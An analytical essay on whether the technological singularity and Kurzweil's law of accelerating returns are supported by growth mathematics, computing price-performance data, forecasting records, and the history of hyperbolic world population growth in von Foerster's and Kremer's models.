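# The singularity as a feedback process, and whether it supports predictions of rapidly growing machine intelligence

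## What the singularity claim says and the growth curves behind it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time at which machine intelligence changes the world so much that people living before it cannot predict what follows. Most writers who expect one argue that technology helps people make better technology, so progress speeds up, and that it will speed up further once machines do the improving themselves, until they far exceed human beings. The argument has two main forms. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, argues from long historical trends, which he sums up as a "law of accelerating returns". I. J. Good, a British mathematician, and later writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue from a single mechanism, machines that design better machines, and call the expected result an intelligence explosion. Both forms are claims about rates of growth. Growth can be fast without speeding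 up, and it can speed up for a while without approaching infinity, so judging either form requires knowing which kind of growth an author predicts and which kind his reasons support.

### The word and its senses

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is a single sentence in Ulam's words, although later writers often quote it as von Neumann's own. It contains no reference to thinking machines or to any particular rate of growth. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. If Ulam meant the technical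 term, which he may not have, he was describing a breakdown of regularity more than a quantity that shoots upwards.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, and reasoned that it could therefore design better machines than people can. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

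Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined the two ideas. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected the cause to be the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. These could come from computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, though he noted that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of ordinary progress. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

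*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) made the idea famous and broadened it again, to a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005) sets the date at 2045 and predicts that the machine intelligence created in that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

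At least three meanings have run together in this history.

The oldest sense is a limit to prediction. Vinge's discarded models belong here, and so does Kurzweil's comparison with the event horizon of a black hole, past which an observer cannot see. It is unclear how strict this limit is supposed to be. Kurzweil himself thinks that people can say meaningful things about life on the other side. One post in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* makes the similar point that simpler creatures understand almost nothing of human thought, yet predict the few parts of human behaviour that matter to them well enough to survive. More importantly, this sense involves no growth curve. One sudden jump in machine ability followed by a century of stagnation would be as hard to forecast as endless acceleration, so an argument that the future is unpredictable does not establish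 that progress will speed up.

Mathematicians use "singularity" more narrowly. A model has a finite-time singularity if some quantity in it grows without limit before a definite date. Kurzweil illustrates the idea with y = 1/x, where y passes every finite bound as x shrinks towards zero. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses the word only in this sense, and he doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Researchers expect the model to stop fitting before the date arrives. Kurzweil explicitly rejects the mathematical sense because he expects growth rates to "remain finite", although extraordinarily large.

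Kurzweil's 2045 is the date by which he expects machines to dwarf human intelligence. Any steady growth will pass any threshold eventually, so the date depends on the threshold, and Kurzweil's looks arbitrary. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts asks why the disruption should wait until machines exceed human intelligence by a factor of a billion, when the events he predicted for the early 2030s would already be disruptive. He expected a thousand dollars of computing in 2030 to be about a thousand times as powerful as a human brain. If computing power doubles every year, raising the threshold a thousandfold delays the date by about ten years. Penguin's summary of his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, still gives 2045, but the event is now that people connect their brains to AI and enhance their intelligence a millionfold.

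People often use the term more loosely too. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the singularity was already under way and described it as one long exponential without a decisive tipping point, which doesn't fit any of the three meanings well.

### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by a constant percentage per unit of time, so its doubling time stays the same. Such growth can be very slow. Ed Felten, a computer scientist sceptical of the singularity, gives everyday examples in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. A bank balance that earns 1 per cent a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23. Exponential growth can also be fast. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after 10 years.

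Exponential growth alone does not produce a finite-time singularity, because an exponential curve has a finite value and a finite slope at every date. Kurzweil writes of a "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive, but the position of the knee depends on the scale of the graph. If a quantity doubles every year, a graph of ten years looks flat until about year 7. A graph of twenty years, drawn at the same size, still looks flat at year 10 and bends near year 17. Someone living through the process would see the same doubling every year. Moore's law, the rule of thumb for the growth of computing capacity, is an example. By Felten's figures, capacity doubled every 18 months for roughly fifty years, which comes to 33 doublings, or about a ten-billion-fold increase, and the curve never became vertical.

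A logistic curve, or S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In symbols, if A is the quantity and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, exponential growth is dA/dt = kA, where k is a constant, and logistic growth is

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K),

where K is the ceiling. While A is small the bracket is close to 1 and hardly matters. Take the same start and the same early doubling time as before, with a ceiling of 1,000. In year 5 the logistic curve stands at 31 and the exponential at 32, a gap of about 3 per cent, which errors of measurement could easily hide. By year 10 the logistic curve has only half the value of the exponential, and it is already so close to its ceiling that it can never quite double again. Kevin Kenny, a reader who commented on Felten's post, observed that many natural processes that look exponential are in fact logistic, and that the turn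 is nearly impossible to predict until one is almost upon it.

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, whereas exponential growth has a constant doubling time. The curve 10/(10 − t), with t in years, starts at 1 and doubles after 5 years, again after another 2.5, and again after another 1.25. The sum of these intervals approaches 10 years as the doublings continue, so the curve doubles infinitely many times before year 10, which is called a finite-time singularity.

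| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 2 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 5 |
| 9 | 512 | 339 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 955 | 489 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | no finite value |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | outside the model |

The hyperbola is by far the lowest of the three curves for most of the decade. It overtakes the exponential less than four days before the end of year 10. Rapid growth and accelerating growth are therefore separate things to look for in data. In a hyperbola, each doubling takes less time than the last, whatever the current speed.

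Real growth must stop following a hyperbola at some point, but Ord argues that a hyperbola can still be a useful model because it may fit across a very large span of capabilities, even if only for a short time. If the hyperbola in the table has a ceiling of 1,000, it gets there about four days before year 10. If the ceiling is a million, it gets there about five minutes before. The model would fail at nearly the same date in both cases, but with the higher ceiling it would have been right over a range a thousand times larger.

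Felten sees no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity and says that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially over time. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputed the second claim in a comment on Felten's post, saying that human population and output had done so over the long run. He agreed that growth rates cannot rise for ever, but for him the question was whether they could climb to 10 or even 100 per cent a year before progress runs into its limits. He thought most people would call a large enough rise a singularity. His standard seems more useful, because it depends on how far and for how long growth rates can rise rather than on whether growth becomes infinite.

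### Feedback loops and the two sources of an exponential

A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes an input to its next round. For example, a microphone placed near its own loudspeaker picks up the sound from the speaker, which then plays it louder. Interest on a bank balance works the same way, because this year's interest earns interest next year.

People sometimes reason as if a loop of this kind had to explode. It need not, and a small generalisation of the earlier equation shows why:

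dA/dt = kA^p.

The growth exponent p expresses how strongly the current level of A affects its further rise. At p = 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement, and growth is exponential. Above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, and growth is hyperbolic (the curve in the table has p = 2 and k = 1/10). At p = 0, the loop has no effect and A rises in a straight line.

When p is between 0 and 1, each improvement speeds up the next, but each doubling takes longer than the last. For example, if p is one half, k is 1 and the quantity starts at 1, the first doubling takes 0.83 years, the second 1.17 and the third 1.66, and the quantity reaches only 36 by year 10. Technology that helps to improve technology could therefore follow this curve, an exponential or a hyperbola. Under other formulas, growth is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. Whether growth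 takes that form depends largely on how long each round of the loop takes.

A technology can grow exponentially without contributing to its own improvement, so exponential growth does not prove that a feedback loop exists. For example, suppose such a technology starts at 1 unit, each researcher adds 1 unit a year, and the number of researchers starts at 1 in the first year and doubles annually. The total goes 1, 2, 4, 8 and reaches 1,024 in year 10, the same as in the self-feeding exponential. The two differ only when hiring stops. If the team stays at the 512 people it had in year 10, the technology gains 512 units a year and reaches 2,560 in year 13, while a self-feeding technology would reach 8,192.

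Economists take this second source seriously. Ord describes a 1995 model by Charles Jones in which new ideas become harder to find as old ones accumulate. With a constant population, technology in the model cannot sustain even exponential growth. Jones suggested that exponential population growth had driven the exponential rise of technology. The inside and outside sources partly overlap here, because better technology had itself allowed the population to grow, and a successful technology likewise attracts money and staff. But these longer feedback loops depend on births, budgets and hiring, any of which can stall while the technology is still improving. A smooth record of exponential growth therefore does not show what will happen when the inputs stop growing.

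### The argument in four premises

For machine intelligence to accelerate through its own contribution to AI research, and to do so for long enough to transform the world, four things have to be true:

1. Better AI does more of the work of improving AI.
2. The gains from that work outrun the rising difficulty of finding further improvements.
3. No other input, such as computing power, data or the time that experiments take, holds the loop back.
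4. The growth lasts long enough before it meets a limit to matter.

Weaker predictions do not require every premise of the singularity claim. Even if the first premise is false, AI could improve rapidly for years as long as companies kept enlarging their research staffs and computing budgets. If AI does take over the work but its gains only keep pace with the growing difficulty of further progress, the result is sustained exponential growth. If its gains fall behind, the feedback loop still helps, but each doubling takes longer than the one before, as in the curve with p = 1/2.

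The fourth premise concerns how large the quantity can get as well as time. In the hyperbola above, growth starts at 10 per cent a year and reaches 20 per cent when the quantity has doubled to 2. If a ceiling stopped growth there, nobody would call it an explosion, even though it had followed a hyperbolic equation.

Vinge considered how the idea might fail. If machines on the level of the human mind could not be built, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work that the trend required. The world would have some very powerful computers but no way to improve them further, and people would probably remember the period as a golden age. In this scenario, the first two premises fail together, because the work becomes harder and machines cannot take it over. As a result, a curve that had looked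 exponential for decades proves to be logistic.

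## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects computing to avoid the stall that Vinge described, because so far a new technology has taken over each time an old one levelled off. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. People use the tools of one stage to build the next, so each advance speeds up the next. A technology that does more per dollar also attracts more money, which speeds up its development further. He concludes from these two feedback loops that the growth rate of technology is growing exponentially, a much stronger claim than steady exponential growth.

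### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The chart shows how many instructions per second a thousand dollars would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines belong to five successive technologies: electromechanical devices like those that processed the 1890 US census, then relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law strictly concerns only integrated circuits, since it describes the number of transistors on a chip. Kurzweil prefers speed per dollar because it also captures better design, such as running many calculations in parallel.

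Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the plot of speed per dollar for the 49 machines curves upwards. Kurzweil estimates that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. He argues that overall growth remains exponential because each new S-curve starts before the last one flattens.

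Kurzweil applies the same idea to technology as a whole. He says the pace of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will produce about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The first decade counts as 20 years, the second as 40 and the tenth as 10,240, and the ten decades total roughly 20,000. But he gives no unit in the essay for measuring a year of progress, so the quantitative argument depends almost entirely on the chart of computers.

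### Where the acceleration comes from

The essay includes a small mathematical model. Let A be computing power per dollar. Kurzweil assumes that A is proportional to the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power available. Together these assumptions give dA/dt = kA, an ordinary exponential. To make growth accelerate he brings in total spending on computers, N, which he assumes rises exponentially:

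dA/dt = kNA.

The percentage growth rate is now kN, so it rises in proportion to the budget. In this model, using better computers to design better computers is not enough to raise that rate. Spending must also grow, and if it stopped growing, A would go back to an ordinary exponential.

There is a slip in the algebra that follows. The solution Kurzweil prints has the form (b^(ct))^(dt), which he calls a double exponential, but multiplying the exponents gives b^(cdt²), whose growth rate rises only in a straight line. The slip does no harm to his forecast, because his equations do lead to a double exponential when solved correctly, and so does the formula that he fits to the twentieth-century data:

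log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

A more serious problem is that N rises on a fixed schedule in the model, while in the verbal argument spending rises with performance. If spending rose with the square root of A, for example, the equation would become dA/dt = kA^1.5, which has a finite-time singularity. Even an exponent slightly above 1 produces a singularity, although a smaller exponent delays it. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (2003) solves the equation with a starting value of 1 and without the constant k. The quantity becomes infinite at time 1 with an exponent of 2, and at time 10 with an exponent of 1.1.

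In an exchange with Vinge and Moravec that year, Kurzweil gave an equation that avoids this result:

dA/dt = kA log A.

Here the percentage growth rate is k log A, so every tenfold increase in A raises the growth rate by the same amount. If A takes three years to go from 10 to 100, it takes another three to reach 10,000 and three more to reach 100 million. Ord shows that a quantity obeying this equation outgrows every exponential but remains finite at every date. The curve is doubly exponential, like the one Kurzweil obtained from rising budgets, but the acceleration comes from the feedback loop itself and would continue even if budgets stopped growing.

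Kurzweil also has physical reasons for rejecting a literal infinity. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he notes that, according to quantum mechanics, even a black hole does not contain infinite mass. He accepts that matter and energy limit computing, but puts the limit very high. In his 2005 book, he estimates that a one-kilogram computer could reach about 10^42 calculations per second without running hot, which is 10^16 times the computing speed he expects a thousand dollars to buy in the mid-2040s.

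### How he arrives at 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil estimates the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. According to the fitted formula in his essay, $1,000 would buy that much computing power late in 2023 and ten billion times as much in 2049.

Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 depends on software as well as hardware. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction of the argument in his 2005 book, he expected researchers to learn the brain's methods from improving scans, so that both would be ready by the end of the 2020s. A computer could then pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge exchanging written messages with the computer and a person could not tell which was which. Kurzweil has bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that this will happen by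 2029.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 rests on a projection of how much computing capacity the world will buy each year. By the early 2030s, he writes, a thousand dollars will buy about 10^17 calculations per second, and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of a thousand dollars, so each year's new machines will have a capacity of 10^26 calculations per second, roughly that of all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, he expects a thousand dollars to buy 10^26 calculations per second, so a year's billion purchases will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

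That calculation requires computing per dollar to double every six months, because going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes about 30 doublings and there are at most about 15 years between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. Kurzweil also gives a more generous figure of 10^20 for the early 2030s, which counts specialised chips and idle computers on the internet, but even from there computing per dollar would have to double every nine months. Exponential growth at the constant 2001 rate would be too slow, so the 2045 date depends on the growth rate continuing to rise.

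### Whether the growth rate of hardware is still rising

Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. If the comparison runs to 2023, where his chart ends, that is 13.5 doublings in 18 years, or one every 16 months. This growth is very fast, but slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001. His formula for the law of accelerating returns predicts a 220,000-fold gain over the same period, about twenty times the gain he reported.

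| Period | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | 3 years | Kurzweil's chart of 2001 |
| 1950–1966 | 2 years | the same chart |
| around 2001 | 1 year | the same chart |
| 2005–2023 | 12 months | forecast of his 2001 formula |
| 2005–2023 | 16 months | his 11,200-fold gain |
| early 2030s to mid-2040s | 6 to 9 months | needed for the 2045 date |

*Ray Kurzweil*, an online collection of his statements from 2022 to 2025, quotes him as saying that computing per dollar has risen 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. That is 56 doublings in about 85 years, or one every 18 months on average, which is close to the pace since 2005. In the 2024 book he describes the trend as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, whereas he used his 2001 chart to show that the line curved. Some of the difference arises because the new chart starts in 1939 and leaves out the slowest decades. Still,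 a straight line on this scale means exponential growth at a constant rate, so it doesn't support a rising growth rate.

Other measurements show slower growth. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow roughly 150-fold over 18 years. Kurzweil plots the best machine available, and recent AI chips reach their top speeds by using less precise numbers, whereas Hobbhahn and Besiroglu tracked a broad range of processors at one fixed precision. By both measures, computing per dollar grew exponentially but doubled less often than Kurzweil's formula predicted.

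There is little evidence for Kurzweil's claim that a new technology always arrives in time. The record up to 2001 contains only four handovers from one technology to the next, and he chose the machines himself. Since then the exponential has continued without the sixth technology he expected. Nanotube computers have not replaced silicon, and the latest machine in his series is an Nvidia chip, an integrated circuit like those of the fifth technology. The continued growth supports his forecast, because pessimists expected the end of Moore's law to stop the trend. But it fits his explanation less well, since specialised and highly parallel silicon chips kept the trend going without any handover.

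In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist Theodore Modis argues that every such trend must flatten soon, because all natural growth follows S-curves and little growth remains once the flattening is visible. By his calculation, an S-curve falls visibly below the exponential it first followed at about 13 per cent of its ceiling, which leaves only a sevenfold increase. He takes Kurzweil's "knee" to be the moment when growth begins to affect society seriously. For US oil production, world population and Moore's law, he finds that this moment came at between 7 and 13 per cent of the ceiling, so at most a 14-fold increase remained.

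The step from "serious effects" to "near the ceiling" seems wrong for computing. Modis defends it by comparison with a tree, which rabbits can still eat when it is below a tenth of its final height. But computers had already changed society by 2005, and computing per dollar has since risen about 150-fold by the most cautious figure above. Ceilings are also very hard to estimate before a curve has bent. Modis fits one S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009, which levels off during this century, and another to the past 2,000 years, which heads for 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700.

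His better reply to the idea of endless handovers is that a chain of small S-curves can itself form one large S-curve, in which each handover after the midpoint adds less than the last. In his model the small curves are short near the beginning of the large one, longest in the middle and short again near the end. A technology's generations last 41 per cent as long as the longest one when the large curve is at either 20 or 80 per cent of its ceiling. Kurzweil treats ever quicker replacement of one technology by another as a sign of acceleration, but in this model it could equally mean that growth is nearing its ceiling.

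### Whether the law holds beyond computing

Kurzweil says that his law covers all of technology. The essay's examples include DNA sequencing, computer memory, communications and miniaturisation, with components then shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per decade in each dimension. Some of these trends have continued. By Kurzweil's figures, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell by about 99.997 per cent between 2005 and 2024, so the same money buys more than 30,000 times as much sequencing.

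Nearly all of these examples concern handling information or making small things smaller. Transport does not fit this pattern. The speed record for a crewed jet aircraft dates from 1976, and the supersonic airliner Concorde left service without a successor. Even in the favourable cases, it matters what the chart measures. Reading a genome has become 30,000 times cheaper, but doctors have not become 30,000 times better at curing disease, and a singularity would need the second kind of progress.

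Kurzweil's 2005 book uses a chart of major turning points from the Big Bang to the internet, which get closer together towards the present, to show that acceleration is universal. Modis collected the data and acknowledges its weaknesses. Only 12 of his 15 lists of milestones were independent. One list had no dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. The lists contained 302 events, which Modis grouped into 28 milestones.

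To estimate how much change each milestone brought, Modis also assumed that all milestones were equally important, and he defined importance as the amount of change multiplied by the time until the next milestone. By this definition, the sooner the next milestone follows, the more change a milestone brings. The finding therefore depends on the spacing of the dates, which depends on which events people thought worth listing. Recent events are easier to remember. When someone told Modis that Facebook belonged on the list, for example, he wondered whether people would know what it was in a thousand years. He concedes that this bias toward recent events could produce the pattern by itself.

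The two curves that Modis fitted to these data lead to very different futures:

| Milestone after the internet | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| first | 2009 | 2033 |
| second | 2015 | 2078 |
| third | 2018 | 2146 |
| fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

In the "exponential" fit, each milestone brings about twice as much change as the last, and the wait for the next one halves. The waits add up to a finite time, as in a hyperbola, so the fit has milestones arriving every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. Kurzweil's chart therefore supports the literal infinity that he rejects, at a date that has already passed, though Modis warned that the date could be off by more than 20 years. The logistic fit does not warrant much confidence either. Modis wrote in 2012 that he saw no obvious candidate for a new milestone, but by 2026 many people would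 probably nominate AI, well before the fit's date of 2033 for the next one.

The physicist Jonathan Huebner used similar evidence to reach the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), Huebner counted the innovations listed in a history of science and technology, divided them by world population, and found that the rate peaked in 1873. Here too the result depends on which events the author chose. Huebner also measured innovations per person, which can fall while the total number keeps rising, and the total determines how fast technology changes. A falling rate per person would still weaken Kurzweil's case, because it would suggest that exponential progress depends on a growing population.

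### Whether enough computation brings intelligence

The estimate of the brain's computing power could easily be wrong. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil uses 10^16 calculations per second for reproducing what the brain does, and 10^19 for simulating every detail of its neurons. He replies that even a large error would shift his dates by only a few years. A thousandfold underestimate would require ten more doublings, which would take about ten years at the pace of 2001 and 13 at the pace since 2005. That delay would not refute his argument, but it is long for a forecast of a specific year.

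Kurzweil admits that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain. According to AI Impacts, he argued that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were each doubling about every year, and that working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts points out that he never compares the speed of this process with the speed of hardware progress, so it is unclear why the software should be ready in time.

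Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this step in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that scientific understanding runs into a "complexity brake". The deeper researchers look into a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge and new theory they need, so understanding slows down even if the data from scans grow exponentially.

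Kurzweil answered in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as Allen and Greaves believed. After compression, the human genome holds only about 50 million bytes, far too few to specify every circuit separately, so the brain must be built from patterns that repeat many times and then learn. This argument limits how much design information the genome contains, but it gives little indication of how long people will need to work out the design. A genome also does nothing without a cell and a growing body, whose chemistry supplies much of what the 50 million bytes do not specify.

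AI then advanced without settling the argument about the brain. Developers built the language models of the 2020s by training large artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without needing to scan a brain. This supports Kurzweil more than his critics, since added computation produced abilities without anyone having to understand them in detail first. Kurzweil preferred reverse-engineering the brain, but his 2001 essay also mentions training large neural networks, and it predicts that computers would learn to read during the 2010s and then work through the world's literature. The essay was wrong about which method would matter most, but roughly right that some method would turn cheap computing into general ability.

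### His record as a forecaster

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted what life would be like in 2009, 2019 and later years. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) reports that he graded his own 108 predictions for 2009, counting 89 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. He rated three others partially correct, two about ten years off and one wrong. His score is 94.4 per cent if the "essentially correct" predictions are counted as correct. Recurrent Ventures' *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions* reports his later claim of 86 per cent accuracy for 147 predictions made since the 1990s.

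John Rennie, who wrote the *IEEE Spectrum* article, objected to the grading. Kurzweil had predicted eyeglasses that project images into the wearer's eyes, and he counted this as correct because some such devices existed and he had never said they would be common. He had also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common, and maintained that many or even most chips were already three-dimensional. A 2008 market survey projected that they would make up only about 25 per cent of the memory market and 6 per cent of the rest by 2015. Rennie also thought that many of the clear successes were unoriginal. France, for instance, had an online service with almost three million terminals in 1987, three years before Kurzweil predicted a networked society in his first book.

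Outside graders have been much less generous. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to judge the predictions. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), they rated fewer than half of the predictions for 2009 as true or mostly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the predictions for 2019, volunteers judged more than half plainly false. Kurzweil had expected that by 2019 most computer images would be projected straight onto the retina and life expectancy would exceed 100 years. Getting nearly half of a long list right ten years ahead is a respectable result for predictions this specific. But the same method did worse over twenty years than over ten, and the 2005 book made predictions forty years ahead.

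Kurzweil has not changed either of his predicted dates. He calls 2029 the "consistent date" for a machine that passes a valid Turing test, and in 2024 he wrote that the world was still "on schedule" for the singularity in 2045. The 2029 prediction is the subject of a bet, so it will be judged. The 2045 prediction would be hard to judge even in 2045, because Kurzweil changed the threshold between the two books, and the world could meet one threshold without meeting the other.

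## Accelerating growth in population and the world economy

World population has a far longer record than the machines in Kurzweil's chart, which covers about a century, and a feedback loop did speed up population growth. According to the figures that the economist Michael Kremer (1993) collected in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the world had 170 million people in the year 1, and its population was growing by about 0.06 per cent a year. By the 1960s it had more than 3 billion people, and the population was growing by 2 per cent a year. That is faster than exponential growth, so Christiano seems right, against Felten, that such growth has happened in human society, although the acceleration ended within living memory.

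### A forecast of infinite population

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American scientist, published a formula for world population in the journal *Science* with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. In most animal populations crowding slows growth. The three argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, as IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) recounts, so a larger population may be better at supporting itself. They assumed that the growth rate rises with the number of people, and fitted the resulting hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

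N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This curve has a growth exponent of almost exactly 2, so the percentage growth rate is nearly proportional to the population. The formula typically missed the 24 estimates by about 7 per cent. It reaches infinity at 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026.

The exact day was a joke, since the margin of error was five and a half years either way. Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and was using the equation to attract attention. He and his colleagues wanted governments to bring the average family down to just above two children. But they took the curve itself seriously, and calculated that someone who had fitted it in Napoleon's time would have come within 30 years of the same date.

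The forecast did well for three decades. The formula gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, and Kremer's table has 5.3 billion. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date, while IBTimes UK reports that it fell behind from about 1993. After that the gap widened quickly. The formula gives about 480 billion people for 1 July 2026. Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026) cites a US Census Bureau projection of 8.2 billion for that month, and Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) gives a United Nations estimate of about 8.3 billion. When 13 November arrived, UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026)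 reported that the acceleration had not continued.

Since the 1960s, population has grown more slowly than exponentially. Had it kept growing at that decade's rate of 2 per cent a year, it would have reached about 11 billion by 2026. Our World in Data puts the peak growth rate at 2.3 per cent in 1963 and the current rate at 0.9 per cent. The world now adds about 69 million people a year, hardly more than the 67 million in a typical year of the 1960s, although the population is more than twice as large.

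The population growth rate peaked three years after the paper appeared, but the total population stayed on or above the model's curve for another thirty years. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the model was still working long after the acceleration had stopped.

### Why more people meant faster growth

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve and gave only a loose reason for it. Kremer supplied a mechanism, which takes three steps.

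The first is an equation for output. If A is the level of technology and land is fixed, a population of N people produces

Y = AN^α,

where α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Kremer then assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that population grows whenever income per person is above subsistence and shrinks whenever it is below. Better technology therefore leads to more people, who are no richer than before. If land accounts for a third of output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, doubling A eventually allows eight times as many people to live.

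The last step runs from people back to technology. Kremer assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention costs the same to make whether ten people use it or ten million, so a population twice as large improves everyone's technology twice as fast. The growth rate of technology is then gN, where g is research productivity per person, and combining this with the other two steps gives

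dN/dt = [g/(1 − α)] × N².

This is a hyperbola with a growth exponent of 2, as in von Foerster's fit. The equation applies to everyone who can share ideas, so it does not imply that populous countries must progress faster than small ones. Kremer found that, among societies that had no contact with one another, those that started with larger populations had faster growth in technology and population, as expected.

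Growth can also accelerate despite diminishing returns. Following a suggestion by Charles Jones, Kremer considers a case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, which is a shrinking percentage as technology advances. Because the number of inventors rises with technology in the model, the growth exponent falls only from 2 to about 1.67, and growth is still hyperbolic.

Other research supports the Malthusian assumption for the period before industrialization. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) compared countries between the years 1 and 1500 and found that those with better land and technology had denser populations but not noticeably higher living standards.

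The last column of this table divides the growth rate by the population, using Kremer's own figures. If the two are proportional, as he predicts, this ratio should stay the same.

| Year | Population, millions | Growth per year | Growth rate per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 BCE | 7 | 0.07% | 9.9 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.33 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.71 |
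| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59 |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% | 0.62 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 0.67 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 0.41 |
| 2026 | about 8,200 | 0.9% | 0.11 |

*The 2026 row uses the Census Bureau and Our World in Data figures; the rest come from Kremer.*

The ratio varied by only about a factor of two from 1650 to 1960, while population rose more than fivefold. The rule fits ancient times poorly. Growth was slower in the year 1 than in 1000 BCE, although there were more than three times as many people. Wars and plagues also interrupted the trend, and the population did not grow in the thirteenth century and fell in the fourteenth. The evidence for Kremer's rule is therefore good for the last few centuries but much weaker for human history as a whole.

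### How the loop broke

Kremer's simplest model assumes that population adjusts to technology immediately. In a more realistic version, population takes time to adjust, so it falls behind as technology improves faster, and income per person rises. Richer families have fewer children, so beyond some income level further progress lowers population growth. Technology still improves, but the improvements no longer produce additional inventors.

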